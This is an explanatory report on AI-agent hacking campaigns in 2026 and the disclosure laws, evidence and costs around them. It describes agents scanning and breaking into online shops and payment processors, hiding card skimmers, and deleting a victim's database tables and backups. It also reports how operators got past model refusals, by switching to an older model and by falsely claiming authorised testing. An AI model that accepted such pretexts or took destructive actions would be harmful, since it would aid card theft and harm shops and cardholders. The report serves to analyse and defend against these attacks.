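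In BNN Bloomberg's copy of the Reuters article, the alt text for the top photograph describes a cybersecurity incident at the insurer Canada Life. The text seems to be left over from another article. Reuters does not mention Canada Life in the story, and nothing connects the company with the October campaign.

Reuters mentions a recent series of hacks in South Korea and Japan that people have attributed to criminals using AI. The story gives no reason to count the Japanese companies in those cases among this hacker's victims, although the hacker's agents also attacked Japanese shops.

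The table sets out the replies as Reuters reported them.

| Company | System | What it confirmed | What it said about data | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deere | Not named | Repairs after the incident, which implies a breach | "No indication" of access to sensitive information | "Necessary remediation actions", without details |
| SharkNinja | A standalone product support site | The hack hit this site | The site carried only product support information | Contained the threat |
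| Cummins | A website that an outside vendor runs | Only that there was a report of a potential attack | No comment reported | Investigating |
| Two smaller businesses | Not published | The compromise | No comment reported | Not published |
| Other victims in the hacker's records | Not published | No reply | No reply | Not known |

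## What official filings and breach notices show

Deere, SharkNinja and Cummins chose what to tell Reuters, and most of the hacker's other victims told it nothing. The law sometimes requires a company to inform its investors, its customers or a regulator about a breach, and the company risks penalties if it misleads them. Such filings and notices would therefore be better evidence about stolen data than a brief statement to a reporter.

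The passages on the victims in Claims Journal's copy of the Reuters story cite no official filings or breach notices. Reuters published the story on 19 October, less than four weeks after the attacks began, when few filings or notices would have been due, so it can't show whether any victim has filed one since. Every disclosure rule also has a threshold, and many breaches fall below all of them.

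### What listed companies must tell investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges announce important events on Form 8-K, a public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In late 2023 the SEC added a section to the form for cyber incidents, Item 1.05. Once a company judges an incident to be material, it has four business days to disclose the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely material impact, according to Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents*.

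An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The four days start when the company decides that an incident is material, not when the break-in happens. If Cummins had decided on Monday 19 October that the attack on its vendor's site was material, it would have had until Friday 23 October to file. If it had taken until 30 November to decide that, the deadline would have been 4 December. The SEC doesn't let companies delay the decision unreasonably, but it sets no fixed deadline for making it. A company can also delay its filing if the US attorney general finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, which seems very unlikely for a hacked shop.

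Having a vendor run the site did not exempt Cummins from the rule, because the SEC's definition covers systems a company uses as well as those it owns. The company's size matters more in deciding whether a breach must be reported. Deere sells tens of billions of dollars of goods a year. If a thief copied 5,000 card numbers from a shop selling Deere caps, the customers would want to know at once, but Item 1.05 exists to inform investors, who might reasonably not care.

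Companies can also report incidents that they don't consider material, usually under Item 8.01, which covers other events. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had disclosed cyber incidents on Form 8-K since April 2024. Of these, 26 used Item 8.01 and 15 used Item 1.05, which the SEC clarified in May 2024 was meant only for material incidents. Levi Strauss filed under Item 8.01 on 7 August 2026, disclosing that an outsider had tricked their way into three employees' computers and taken some corporate information. It said it believed no consumer data was affected. The item number on an 8-K about a hack is therefore worth checking before concluding that the company thought the incident serious.

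SharkNinja is a Cayman Islands company, but it files the same forms as an American company, so Item 1.05 should apply to it as it does to Deere and Cummins. Board Cybersecurity's *SharkNinja, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026) reproduces part of its annual report on Form 10-K, dated 2 March, and SharkNinja (2026) filed a quarterly report on Form 10-Q in August. Many foreign companies listed in New York instead file annual reports on Form 20-F and announce events on Form 6-K, which does not have the four-day deadline.

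Both of those filings came before the October campaign, so neither covers it. The annual report describes SharkNinja's security programme, which the company bases on a widely used framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. That helps investors compare companies, but it doesn't show how well one particular support site was protected.

SharkNinja and Cummins had until 9 November to file their quarterly reports on Form 10-Q for the period that ended on 30 September. The form has no section for cyber incidents, and a company can leave out a minor one. Deere's annual report may be more informative. Its financial year ended on 1 November, so the report isn't due until the end of December. In the cybersecurity section, Deere has to describe whether cyber threats, including past incidents, have materially affected the company or are reasonably likely to. If Deere answers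 no, the breach could have been harmless, or it could have involved a theft of customer data too small to affect the company's finances.

The cybersecurity section of the annual report may become shorter. According to JD Supra's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*, the possible changes include simpler descriptions of cybersecurity policies and governance, partly to avoid "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices." This would change Item 106, which requires the annual descriptions, but not the four-day deadline for disclosing material incidents.

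### Reports to the US government

Another US law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), will eventually require some companies to report substantial incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported in July that the rule implementing the law had already missed one legal deadline. The rule also missed its September target, and Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported on 10 November that it was still awaiting White House review.

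The October hacker's victims therefore had no duty to report under this law. CISA accepts voluntary incident reports, and has expanded its form to ask for more technical detail about the attackers' methods. Even if the new rule were in force, the public would probably learn little from it, because companies would report to the agency and the law exempts those reports from freedom-of-information requests. Cummins and Deere might count as critical manufacturers, but a break-in at a minor website would probably not be substantial enough to require a report.

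Police forces and cyber agencies sometimes publish what they know, usually after an arrest or when they want other organisations to look for the same intruders. The FBI and nine other agencies did so on 8 October, but their advisory was about different hackers.

### What US states require

State law mostly determines whether customers in the United States must be told about a breach. Every state requires businesses to notify residents when someone obtains certain kinds of personal data about them, and the law of the customer's home state normally applies. The data covered usually includes a person's name combined with a Social Security number, driver's licence number or payment card details, but generally not names, addresses and past orders on their own. In most states, a shop would therefore not have to notify customers if a thief copied only its mailing list and their order histories.

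State breach laws differ in ways that matter for attacks like these. In California, a card number counts as personal information only together with any security code needed to use it, while in Massachusetts it counts with or without the code. California's law applies when someone has acquired the data or the company reasonably believes they have. New York's also covers unauthorised access, so an agent that displayed a few rows of an order database to test a password would be more likely to trigger it. Many states exempt encrypted data unless the thief also got the key, but this may not help a shop whose server the agents controlled, because the key may be on the same server.

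California also protects an email address combined with a password. So a company could have to notify people who had accounts on its support site if the intruder got their passwords, even if the site has never taken an order.

Since January 2026, California has given companies 30 days from discovering a breach to notify customers. If more than 500 Californians are affected, the company must also send a sample of the letter to the state's attorney general within 15 days of notifying them, and the attorney general posts these letters online. A company that discovered on 19 October that a thief had copied its Californian customers' card details would have had until 18 November to write to them, and until 3 December at the latest to send the sample. But the law allows more time if a company needs it to determine the scope of a breach, so a firm that knew only that somebody had put a web shell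 on its server could lawfully still be investigating in December.

### The thresholds in Canada, Australia and Japan

The October hacker also targeted shops in Canada, Australia and Japan. None of these countries has a list quite like the American ones, and whether a customer hears about the same theft could depend on the country.

Under Canada's federal privacy law, a company must report a breach to the Privacy Commissioner and notify the people affected if the breach creates a real risk of significant harm to them. Such harm includes identity theft, financial loss and damage to reputation. To judge the risk, the company must consider how sensitive the data is and how likely somebody is to misuse it. It must also keep a record of every breach of personal data for two years, even a harmless one, and the Commissioner can ask to see the records.

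In Australia, a company must tell the Information Commissioner and the people at risk about a breach if a reasonable person would expect serious harm to be likely. A company that suspects such a breach has 30 days to assess it. It need not notify anyone if it acts quickly enough to make serious harm unlikely, for example by cancelling stolen passwords before anyone uses them. Most businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or less are exempt, which may include some of the smaller shops on the hacker's list.

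Japan has the lowest reporting threshold of the three for hacking. Since April 2022, companies have had to report a proven or likely leak to the Personal Information Protection Commission, and notify the people affected, if it probably resulted from a wrongful act such as hacking. This applies however few people are affected and even if the data is only names and addresses. The company must send a first report within about three to five days and a full one within 60 days. In 2024 the Commission extended the duty to data that a company is about to collect, which covers skimmers.

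Lawmakers in all three countries have been revising or debating their privacy laws, so a company with a deadline should read the current text.

### Three kinds of breach under these rules

The table applies these rules to three invented cases. In the first, agents break into a support site that holds no customer data. In the second, a thief copies customers' names and addresses from a site that a vendor runs for a manufacturer. In the third, a thief copies card numbers and security codes from a shop.

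| Rule | Support site without customer data | Vendor's site with names and addresses | Shop with copied card data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state laws | No notice | Usually no notice | Customers, and in many states the attorney general |
| Canada | No notice | Commissioner and customers, if there is a real risk of significant harm | Commissioner and customers |
| Australia | No notice | Commissioner and customers, if serious harm is likely | Commissioner and customers, unless the shop is exempt or has prevented the harm |
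| Japan | No notice | Commission and customers | Commission and customers |
| SEC, for listed companies | Investors, if the incident is material | Investors, if it is material to the manufacturer | Investors, if it is material to the shop's owner |

SharkNinja's account of its breach matches the support site. If that account is right, the company probably had no legal duty to tell anybody, and its answer to Reuters may be the fullest statement it ever makes. A customer database on the same server would create such a duty, and in Japan so would a contact form that stores people's names and questions.

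The vendor's site is the closest match to what Cummins described, although nobody has published what that site held. In cases like this, notice often involves two steps, each of which takes time. State laws generally require a vendor that holds a client's customer data to tell the client about a breach, and the client then has to notify the customers. In Japan, too, a vendor can meet its duty to report by informing the client. A breach of the same list of names could also lead to notification letters for people in Osaka but not for those in Ohio.

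A shop that has lost card data is usually also required by contract to tell the bank that processes its payments. The bank and the card networks can then watch for fraud and replace the cards. None of that is public, so a customer may get a new card in the post without learning which shop lost the old number.

### How to read a missing notice

A listed company that files nothing under Item 1.05 has probably not judged the breach material, at least not yet. Its customers can conclude very little from the missing filing. Most of the October victims were probably not listed companies, since the hacker was mainly looking for medium-sized online shops.

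Customers can learn more from the California attorney general's list. If a company is missing from it after 3 December, that is evidence that the company did not know by 19 October that a thief had taken the card details of more than 500 Californians. The company could still have lost the card details of 400 Californians or the addresses of a million, or it could have failed to detect a theft.

Regulators in the other countries publish less about individual cases. The Canadian and Australian commissioners mostly release statistics, so a company can meet all its legal duties without being publicly named, unless a customer shows their notification letter to a reporter.

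Lawsuits are a poor substitute for breach notices because customers seldom sue over a theft they haven't heard about. Many suits are filed soon after the notices go out and rely on those notices for their facts. A complaint may allege more than the company admitted, but the customers' lawyers often know little more than their clients until the company has to hand over its records.

Even if a notice arrives, it may be hard to connect with the October campaign. A company has no general duty to tell its customers who the hacker was or whether AI agents were involved, and it may not know. The dates would be the best clue, since this hacker's attacks began on 25 September and continued into mid-October. But other criminals were breaking into online shops in the same weeks, some of them with Cairn, so a matching date would be a reason to ask the company for more information, not proof that this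 hacker was responsible.

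## The 600,000 card records found by Gambit Security

The evidence of data theft is much firmer for the Gambit campaign than for the October campaign, because Gambit Security recovered the operator's staging server and found stolen data on it. The operator had left the server open to the internet, according to InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026). Gambit had previously investigated another criminal operation that used AI. That operation lasted two and a half months and took more than 1,000 prompts, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records*.

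Sela calls his September report interim. The campaign was still running when he published it, and he expected the real damage to be larger than he could show.

### How the campaign ran

The operator used three open-source harnesses. Strix searched websites for weaknesses, and Cairn tried to exploit weaknesses to take control of servers. Hermes, an agent with long-term memory, directed the campaign and did much of the work after a break-in.

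Strix and Cairn ran on the Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek. Hermes ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, and Sela notes that the operator used it after newer models had refused the requests. The Jerusalem Post's headline, *Hackers use Chinese AI models to steal over half million credit cards*, leaves out the American model that helped direct the attacks.

According to *ИИ-агенты взломали десятки магазинов и украли данные 600 тысяч карт* (Antipov, 2026), the operator preferred shops that ran their own software, expecting them to be more promising targets. The operator once loaded 301 possible targets in one batch and told the agent to look only for serious faults. Between 23 and 31 August, Strix ran 146 times against 138 hosts, averaging a little over four hours per run. The runs totaled 633 hours but took only 195 hours of real time, so about three were running at once.

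The operator then launched 105 attack projects in Cairn between 10 and 15 September. Gambit counted at least 27 companies compromised "to varying degrees" in those six days, though Reuters later reported 25.

Dividing 27 by 105 gives a success rate of 26 percent, about three times that of the October campaign, but the comparison is unreliable. Somebody had deleted 57 of the 105 projects, so Sela could track the progress of only 48. If the deleted projects included break-ins that left no other trace, the true rate was higher than 26 percent. Gambit also counted companies where the agents gained less control than the October hacker's goal required.

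### The companies Gambit described

Sela describes four of the victims without naming them: a Fortune 500 hospitality company, a major US airline, a large private US distributor of industrial supplies and a US online fashion retailer. The distributor can't be Deere, SharkNinja or Cummins, because all three are publicly traded.

He says the operator had "some level of access to the assets" of these four. An asset can be almost any machine, website or account a company owns, so the phrase could cover anything from an old promotional page to the hotel group's booking system.

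Sela's summary attributes the 600,000 card records to two companies and separately lists the access to the four companies, including the airline and the hotel group, so the records did not necessarily come from either of those. This is easy to miss in the press coverage. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of stolen records in one sentence and describes the four companies in the next.

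Press accounts of the report also mention two smaller victims, a US wine retailer and a bicycle seller. Besides having data stolen, one could not remove a skimmer and the other lost part of its database.

### What the card records contained

In the most detailed breakdown of the records, Antipov reports that US banks issued 488,372 of the cards, or 79 percent. The figure of about 488,000 in some other reports comes from this US count. The count and percentage imply a total of roughly 618,000 cards, about 130,000 of them from banks outside the United States. Thousands belonged to customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland, Singapore, Australia, France and other countries.

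The first digits of a card number identify the issuing bank, so researchers can sort cards by country without knowing anything about their owners. The 488,372 figure is therefore a count of American cards rather than American people, and some customers will have had two cards on file.

Sela counts only "unexpired" cards. A card is unexpired until the date printed on it, even if the bank has cancelled it, so some of the 618,000 were probably useless to a thief. Antipov calls them valid, which is a stronger claim. The thief may also have taken expired cards that Gambit did not count.

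Including expired cards can change a total a great deal. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) describes a separate theft, which the security firm SOCRadar discovered in November. Only 400,250 of those cards were unexpired. The theft Gambit found included more unexpired cards, although its headline total is smaller.

Gambit left out expired cards and grouped cards by bank, so the records must have included expiry dates and at least the start of each card number. The thief could probably read the full numbers too. In one break-in that Antipov describes, an agent found the encryption key for Magento, a widely used program for running online shops, and decrypted the shop's stored card numbers.

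Neither Antipov nor Constantin mentions names, addresses or security codes when describing the stolen cards. The codes may well have been missing, because card industry rules forbid shops to keep them once a bank has approved a payment. But not every business follows the rules, and about a quarter of the cards in the SOCRadar case came with their security codes.

Nobody appears to have reported that the operator sold any of the 600,000 records, or that anyone made a purchase with one. The lack of reports is weak evidence that the records weren't misused, because a thief can hold card data for months before selling it, and a bank that sees a fraudulent purchase often can't tell where the thief got the number.

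### What a thief can do with them

Selling hundreds of thousands of stolen cards is usually easier than using them. Group-IB's *The dark side of automation and rise of AI agent* describes markets for stolen financial data on encrypted messaging services and dark web sites. How useful a record is to a buyer depends largely on which fields it contains. ThreatRoundup notes that the operator in the SOCRadar case had arranged the records in the eight-column layout that card sellers use and call "fullz".

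| What the thief has | What it makes possible | What may still prevent fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Card number and expiry date | Buying from online shops that don't ask for a security code | Most shops ask for the code, and the bank may notice unusual spending |
| The security code as well | Buying from many more online shops | The bank may ask the owner to approve the purchase by phone |
| The name and billing address as well | Passing a check that compares the address with the bank's records | A new delivery address may look suspicious |
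| An email address or phone number as well | Posing as the bank or the shop to trick the owner into giving an approval code | The owner may recognise the trick |

The main danger is fraudulent online purchases, since none of these fields lets a thief copy the chip in a physical card. European banks generally have to ask the cardholder to approve an online purchase, with exceptions such as small sums. American banks ask much less often, so the large share of American cards probably made the collection more useful to criminals.

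Before using or selling a card, thieves often test it with a small purchase to see whether the bank has cancelled it. cside's *AI-Agent Based Credit Card Testing Bots* (2026) describes an AI-driven run that tested 10,000 cards in 48 hours and found 600 that worked. It also cites Visa's estimate that these attacks cause $1.1 billion in fraud a year, and that fraud follows within five days on a third of the affected accounts. cside sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger.

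At the speed of that run, testing 618,000 cards one at a time would take about four months. Ten simultaneous runs would take less than two weeks. Banks therefore have some time to cancel stolen cards, but only if they soon learn which ones.

Cardholders should lose little money. US federal law limits a customer's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, and for online purchases the bank usually takes the money back from the shop that accepted the card. Customers still have to notice the charges, report them and update every subscription that used the old number.

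### How many sites had skimmers

The operator exported the 600,000 records from the two companies' own systems, according to Antipov. That total would not include any cards the skimmers collected, and nobody has published an estimate of how many there were.

Skimmed records can be more useful to thieves than stored ones, because customers type in details that shops aren't allowed to keep. Commerce Security Authority's *Skimmer Ran 4 Days at Checkout* describes an unrelated attack on a ticket seller in October 2026, in which a skimmer captured card numbers, security codes, expiry dates, billing postcodes and email addresses.

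Published counts of the infected sites differ widely. Sela's summary refers to skimmers on five companies' websites. Three days later, InternetUA reported 19 confirmed sites and more than 100 others linked to the campaign. Antipov and Constantin attribute the same figures to Gambit, and Antipov adds them to get a total of at least 119 sites. The Jerusalem Post still reported five on 28 September.

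Several outlets credit Gambit with the same breakdown, so the press did not invent the larger numbers. The summary's figure of five companies is most likely an earlier or narrower count that Gambit never updated to match its fuller findings. The Jerusalem Post's article is later, but its wording closely follows the summary, so it doesn't make five the more current figure. For the 27 companies that Gambit identified as victims in September, 19 is the better number to use.

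Gambit found the other 100 or so sites by searching for skimmers connected to the same infrastructure. This is good evidence that the stolen details went to the same operator or to somebody who shared the operator's servers, but it doesn't show that AI agents broke into those shops. The operator could have installed some of the skimmers by hand or bought access from another criminal.

According to the headline of *Massive Chinese hack uses AI agents to steal over 600,000 credit cards* (Fadilpašić, 2026), the malware hit "hundreds of sites", more than the 119 Antipov counted. The exaggeration may have started with Gambit, whose report title describes AI agents "breaking into hundreds of Online Retailers". According to the body of that report, hundreds of retailers were attacked, but fewer were broken into. "Chinese hack" also goes too far because, as Constantin points out, Gambit doesn't tie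 the campaign to any country or known group.

To hide the skimmers, the agents usually added the code to a file that the shop's website already used, then reset the file's date so that the change would not stand out. In one of the typed prompts that Sela quotes, the operator asks whether the code on a confirmation page would be noticeable.

At the wine retailer, the agents had left a scheduled task on the server that reinstalled the skimmer every two minutes. A shop in this position can delete the skimmer and find its checkout page clean, but the skimmer may be back in time to steal the next customer's card details. To stop this, the shop has to find and remove the task and close whatever access the intruder still has.

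### The shop that lost its data

An agent also deleted 180 tables from the bicycle seller's database, including backups that the shop's administrators had made, according to Antipov. The agent had created temporary tables there to process the information it was stealing. When it cleaned up afterwards, it selected tables to delete by name, but its selection was far too broad.

Suppose an agent names its own tables "copy_1" and "copy_2", then deletes every table whose name begins with "copy". If the shop's staff had saved last month's orders as "copy_orders", the agent would delete those too. A backup in the same database helps when an employee makes a mistake, but an intruder with full access can delete it along with the original. The shop's losses would depend on whether it also kept copies elsewhere, and that isn't in the press accounts.

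The agent probably destroyed the backups by accident, since wrecking a shop draws attention and makes it useless to a thief. But other deletions in this campaign were deliberate. Hermes had instructions to delete the original payment information from a shop's Magento database after stealing it, and the operator's prompts include orders to clear traces from a target.

This kind of deletion also makes it harder to warn customers. A shop normally works out whom to notify by checking which records an intruder could reach. If the agent copied the payment details and then erased the originals, the shop may need old backups or its bank's records to find out whose card details the thief has.

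Sela mentions one victim, the bicycle seller, whose data an agent destroyed during cleanup. He also writes that deletion or cleanup caused disruption "in some of the breaches", so other victims may have been affected less severely.

### How Gambit supports its claims

Sela relies on three kinds of evidence. The first is files Gambit had from the staging server, including stolen data and the operator's tools. The second is skimmers that Gambit saw on shops' live websites or found recorded in the logs of website-scanning services. The third is the agents' own logs and reports, which can be wrong for the same reasons as the reports on the October hacker's control panels.

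Sela accepts that the agents may have made false claims, but says Gambit could check a substantial part of what they reported against the stolen files and the live skimmers, and found it accurate. Gambit accepted claims it couldn't check only together with technical logs, such as a server's recorded response or a list of the files an agent had opened. Sela adds that a few errors are still possible.

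This is a sensible way to treat the logs, but the claims Gambit could check were not a random sample. A skimmer runs in the customer's browser, so an outsider can find it, and an agent can easily confirm that it has installed one. It is harder for anyone, including the agent, to be sure what an airline's internal server contains. Agents that were right about skimmers may have been wrong more often about their access to the airline. The technical logs reduce this problem because the responses they record come from the victim's computer, not the model.

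The count of 27 companies doesn't depend heavily on unchecked claims. Gambit confirmed skimmers at 19 of the 27 targets it had identified, so if these are the same 27 companies, the logs are the only evidence for at most eight. Only a handful of the more than 100 break-ins reported for the October campaign have similar confirmation.

The card records have the best support because Gambit had the data itself. But criminals sometimes pad their collections with old numbers or invented ones, which a program can easily generate in the right format. The banks could confirm which numbers are real by checking them against their accounts, but none appears to have commented publicly. Constantin notes that her publication, The Next Web, had not independently verified Gambit's findings.

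### What the campaign cost

The operator paid for the models through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models from one account. By 25 August, the account showed $7,005.71 in spending over four weeks. The operator continued for three more weeks at about twice the daily number of model calls, so Sela estimates the total at between $12,000 and $18,000.

If each call had cost the same as before, the last three weeks would have added about $10,500, for a total of $17,500, near the top of Sela's range. The total would be lower if the later calls were cheaper, perhaps because Cairn was using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

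The figure of $25 per company comes from the operator's review of costs. The 101 completed scans cost an average of $25.46 per target, ranging from $3.13 to $79.31. Together they cost about $2,570, a small part of the total. A scan looks for weaknesses, and the operator may still have to pay for a break-in afterwards, so the Jerusalem Post's "25$ per attack" is misleading if readers take it as the price of a successful attack.

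The cost of each successful break-in is harder to estimate. Dividing the $12,000 to $18,000 among the 27 companies gives $444 to $667 each, but this is too high, because the money also paid for earlier break-ins. Sela writes that the campaign had affected at least tens of other companies since July. If the total was 60 companies, the cost was $200 to $300 each.

The attacks cost very little for the amount of data stolen. The operator spent two to three cents on models per card record, even without counting the data the skimmers collected. As InternetUA notes, the cost figures may not cover the operator's preparations and servers. They also leave out the operator's time. Typing 1,951 prompts is a fair amount of work, though far less than breaking into the same companies by hand.

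### Warning the victims and taking down the servers

Sela says Gambit contacted "many" of the affected organisations, so some may not have heard from it directly. He thanks the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tells network owners about security problems, and researcher Daniel Gordon for helping to notify victims and take down infrastructure.

Gambit also passed the stolen card details to organisations that alert the issuing banks, according to Antipov. This is probably the most useful step for the cardholders, because a bank can act without waiting for the shop to investigate. But it can't protect customers whose details a skimmer sent to a server that Gambit never saw.

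Gambit worked with Shadowserver and Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, to block the attacker's servers. Cloudflare said the attacker kept creating new ones, InternetUA reported on 25 September.

Blocking a server that receives stolen card data can stop a skimmer script from delivering it, even while the script remains on the shop's website. But an intruder who still has access to the shop can change the script to send the data to a new address. Each shop has to remove the script and shut the intruder out, and a small shop may not have anyone who knows how to do that.

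Shadowserver has since begun to look for the attackers' tools as well. The Shadowserver Foundation's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026), published on 25 November, describes daily scans for exposed copies of 15 harnesses, including Cairn and Strix. The scans found around 4,200 copies on 23 November, though most were of a different harness, ARTEX. Shadowserver gives network owners the detailed results for free, so a hosting company can learn that one of its customers is running such a tool. The company then has to find out what the customer is using it for, because security testers run the same software.

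## Other thefts carried out with Cairn, and whether the cases are linked

The October hacker probably ran 14 of the more than 20 open panels that Fagerland judged likely to be malicious, which leaves at least seven run by other people. One of these people stole a large amount of card data, and another tried to get AI agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. In November, two more investigations described people using Cairn, first against chip makers and civil society groups and then against payment companies.

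### The other hackers on the open panels

Arghire counts at least three groups abusing Cairn, which would fit the October hacker, the card thief and the person who tried to rob an exchange. But EconoTimes' October article says a separate operation's panel had English-language instructions to steal both cards and cryptocurrency, so the last two may have been the same person.

A written order to rob an exchange is good evidence of the operator's intent, but nobody has reported that the robbery succeeded. An exchange would probably notice missing coins, and outsiders could look for a theft without access to the exchange's computers because most cryptocurrency transfers appear on a public ledger.

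Stolen card data leaves no public trace of that kind. An agent may copy some card numbers onto Cairn's shared board, or it may only report how many a database contains. If it copies the numbers, someone reading the board can tell that card data got out, but would need the hacker's own files to know how much. Those files may have been on the data drop whose password Fagerland saw in one of the tasks, though he doesn't say whose drop it was.

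### Intrusions at chip companies, a union and a standards body

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the first of the November investigations on 12 November. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) describes it in full. In August and September, Chinese-speaking attackers used Cairn in 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, and gained access or took data at 10 of them. Seven targets were in the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, three in defence or defence policy, and four in human rights and civil society.

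The largest set of records belonged to a US teachers' union, where Cairn logged access to more than a million member records, about 31,000 contacts and the staff's password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to guess). The attackers also accessed about 500 user records from a programme tied to defence policy, some of which included military or government email addresses.

EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) notes that the findings don't establish that the attackers copied every record they accessed. This matters most for the million union members. An agent that queries a database for its member count gets back one number, while an agent that requests the whole table gets a million names. A log entry about "access" could refer to either query, or to anything in between.

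Some of the other damage is easier to verify because the attackers changed the victims' own systems. At a semiconductor company, they created administrator accounts and an API token that would let them return. At an industry standards body, they overwrote a live ballot document, and they could also log in as any customer and control meetings and votes. Changing a ballot may do more harm than copying a mailing list, but a count of stolen records would not include it.

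Ten out of 19 is a much higher success rate than the October hacker's 8 to 10 percent. Unit 42 counted any unauthorised access or data retrieval as a success, whereas the October hacker's agents had to gain the ability to run commands on a server. These attackers also did more of the preparation themselves. One task against a semiconductor equipment supplier included the addresses of the company's remote-access gateways and shared passwords for several sites. When DeepSeek V4 Flash failed against a target, the attackers seem to have tried again with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. EconoTimes notes that the researchers couldn't match every operation to a target, so 19 is a minimum and nobody can say how many of the 25 succeeded.

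Neither DeepSeek's models nor GLM 5.2, which ran 13 of the operations, refused the work. The attackers told them in Chinese that every job was authorised security testing, and each operation generated a file declaring that the client had approved it. Cairn's standard instructions already tell the model never to refuse a task. This is slightly at odds with its author's statement that harmful hacking was not the intention, although honest testers also need a model that follows their instructions.

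### Card theft from payment processors

SOCRadar, another security firm, reported on 30 November that someone had used AI agents to steal 737,793 card numbers from three payment processors. The firm had found the operator's server open on the internet. According to *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Payment Cards From Three Payment Processors* (Faisal, 2026), the server's contents included stolen database exports, attack tools, session histories and detailed logs from two harnesses.

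According to ThreatRoundup, the operator began with 188 websites of high-risk merchants and worked out which companies processed their payments. Between 17 and 25 November, Strix searched 26 payment and affiliate companies for weaknesses. SOCRadar believes, with medium confidence, that Cairn's agents then extracted the payment cards. The headline *737,793 Payment Cards Found on Server Linked to AI-Assisted Attacks* (Paganini, 2026) is accurate whichever program extracted them.

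The three processors were a Spanish platform that routes payments for shops, a British payment gateway and an aggregator that serves the Russian market. *AI-Assisted Cybercrime Campaign Stole 737,793 Payment Card Numbers* (Ahmed, 2026) places the aggregator in Russia, while ThreatRoundup calls it "Russia-facing", which could also describe a company based elsewhere.

Of the cards, 400,250 were unexpired and 184,965 came with their security codes. A thief would most want unexpired cards with codes, but there could be anywhere from zero to 184,965 of those, because the two figures add up to less than the total number of cards.

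The processors in this case served online pharmacies, betting sites, supplement sellers and similar businesses. A theft from a processor exposes those businesses' customers even if the businesses themselves were not hacked. No connection has been reported between the processors and Deere, SharkNinja or Cummins.

The figure in iTnews' *AI agents helped steal 93,000 Australian card numbers* probably comes from this theft, because Australia was one of the main countries where banks had issued the cards. Readers could easily mistake it for a figure from the October case, because that hacker also attacked Australian shops. The Gambit campaign is also an unlikely source, since Gambit found only thousands of Australian cards.

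SOCRadar's evidence of data theft is very strong. It had the stolen files, and the operator had also compared hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents, to check that the files arrived intact at a second server.

SOCRadar's 737,793 cards are "structurally valid", which means only that they have the right format. The operator also took a total of about four million records from five organisations, but these are not cards. SOCRadar has not seen the data for sale, though the operator had arranged it as if to sell it.

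The same operator, who was looking for card data, gained control of the operating system at a fourth payment processor but apparently got no cards. SOCRadar found no card data from that company, which may have kept it on another machine, or the operator may have run out of time. This is probably the most useful comparison for the October victims, because the October hacker's agents sought much the same kind of access, and a product support site would be less likely than a payment processor to hold card data.

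The operator also generated about 129.6 million username and password combinations to try on payment and betting sites, but the surviving logs contain no successful logins.

The price of about $3 per target covers only the search for weaknesses. According to Faisal, 24 of Strix's 28 runs cost $75.77 in model fees. The $3 figure excludes whatever the operator paid for the agents that extracted the cards, so it isn't comparable to the October campaign's $50 per break-in.

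### Whether one operator was behind several of the cases

No investigator appears to have publicly identified the October hacker as the operator in any other case. Fagerland puts the October hacker in a separate cluster, and Reuters treats the Gambit campaign as a separate case. Constantin reported that Gambit doesn't tie the operator in that campaign to any country or known group. SOCRadar has medium confidence in its account of the role and motive of the operator it describes, but low confidence about that person's or group's identity.

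Unit 42 makes the strongest claim about who was responsible. It has moderate confidence that its case was intelligence collection linked to China, and thinks one person or a small team ran it. It bases this on the Chinese instructions, the Chinese models and the choice of targets, but says the evidence doesn't confirm that the Chinese government was involved.

The table compares the main features of the four better-documented cases.

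| | Gambit campaign | October campaign | Unit 42's case | SOCRadar's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | July to September | 25 September to mid-October | August and September | 17–25 November |
| Main targets | Online shops | Online shops | Chip, defence and civil society organisations | Payment companies |
| Apparent aim | Card theft | Access to shops and payment systems, to make money later | Intelligence | Card theft |
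| Tools besides Cairn | Strix and Hermes | Playwright | A private set of attack instructions | Strix |
| Models | GLM, DeepSeek and Claude Opus 4.6 | Possibly DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro | DeepSeek |
| Best evidence of data theft | Stolen files | None published | Cairn's logs | Stolen files |

On this evidence, the Gambit operator is the most likely of these people to be the October hacker. Both gave orders in Chinese and used Cairn against online shops, many of them American. The Gambit operator launched the last known batch of Cairn projects by 15 September, and the October campaign began ten days later. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also appears in Gambit's findings and in a label in NorForge's data.

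These similarities narrow the field of suspects only somewhat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 criminals were using Cairn in September, that half of them gave orders in Chinese and that half attacked shops. If the two habits were unrelated, ten people would fit both. Knowing that the attacker used a particular cheap model would hardly reduce that number if many of them used it.

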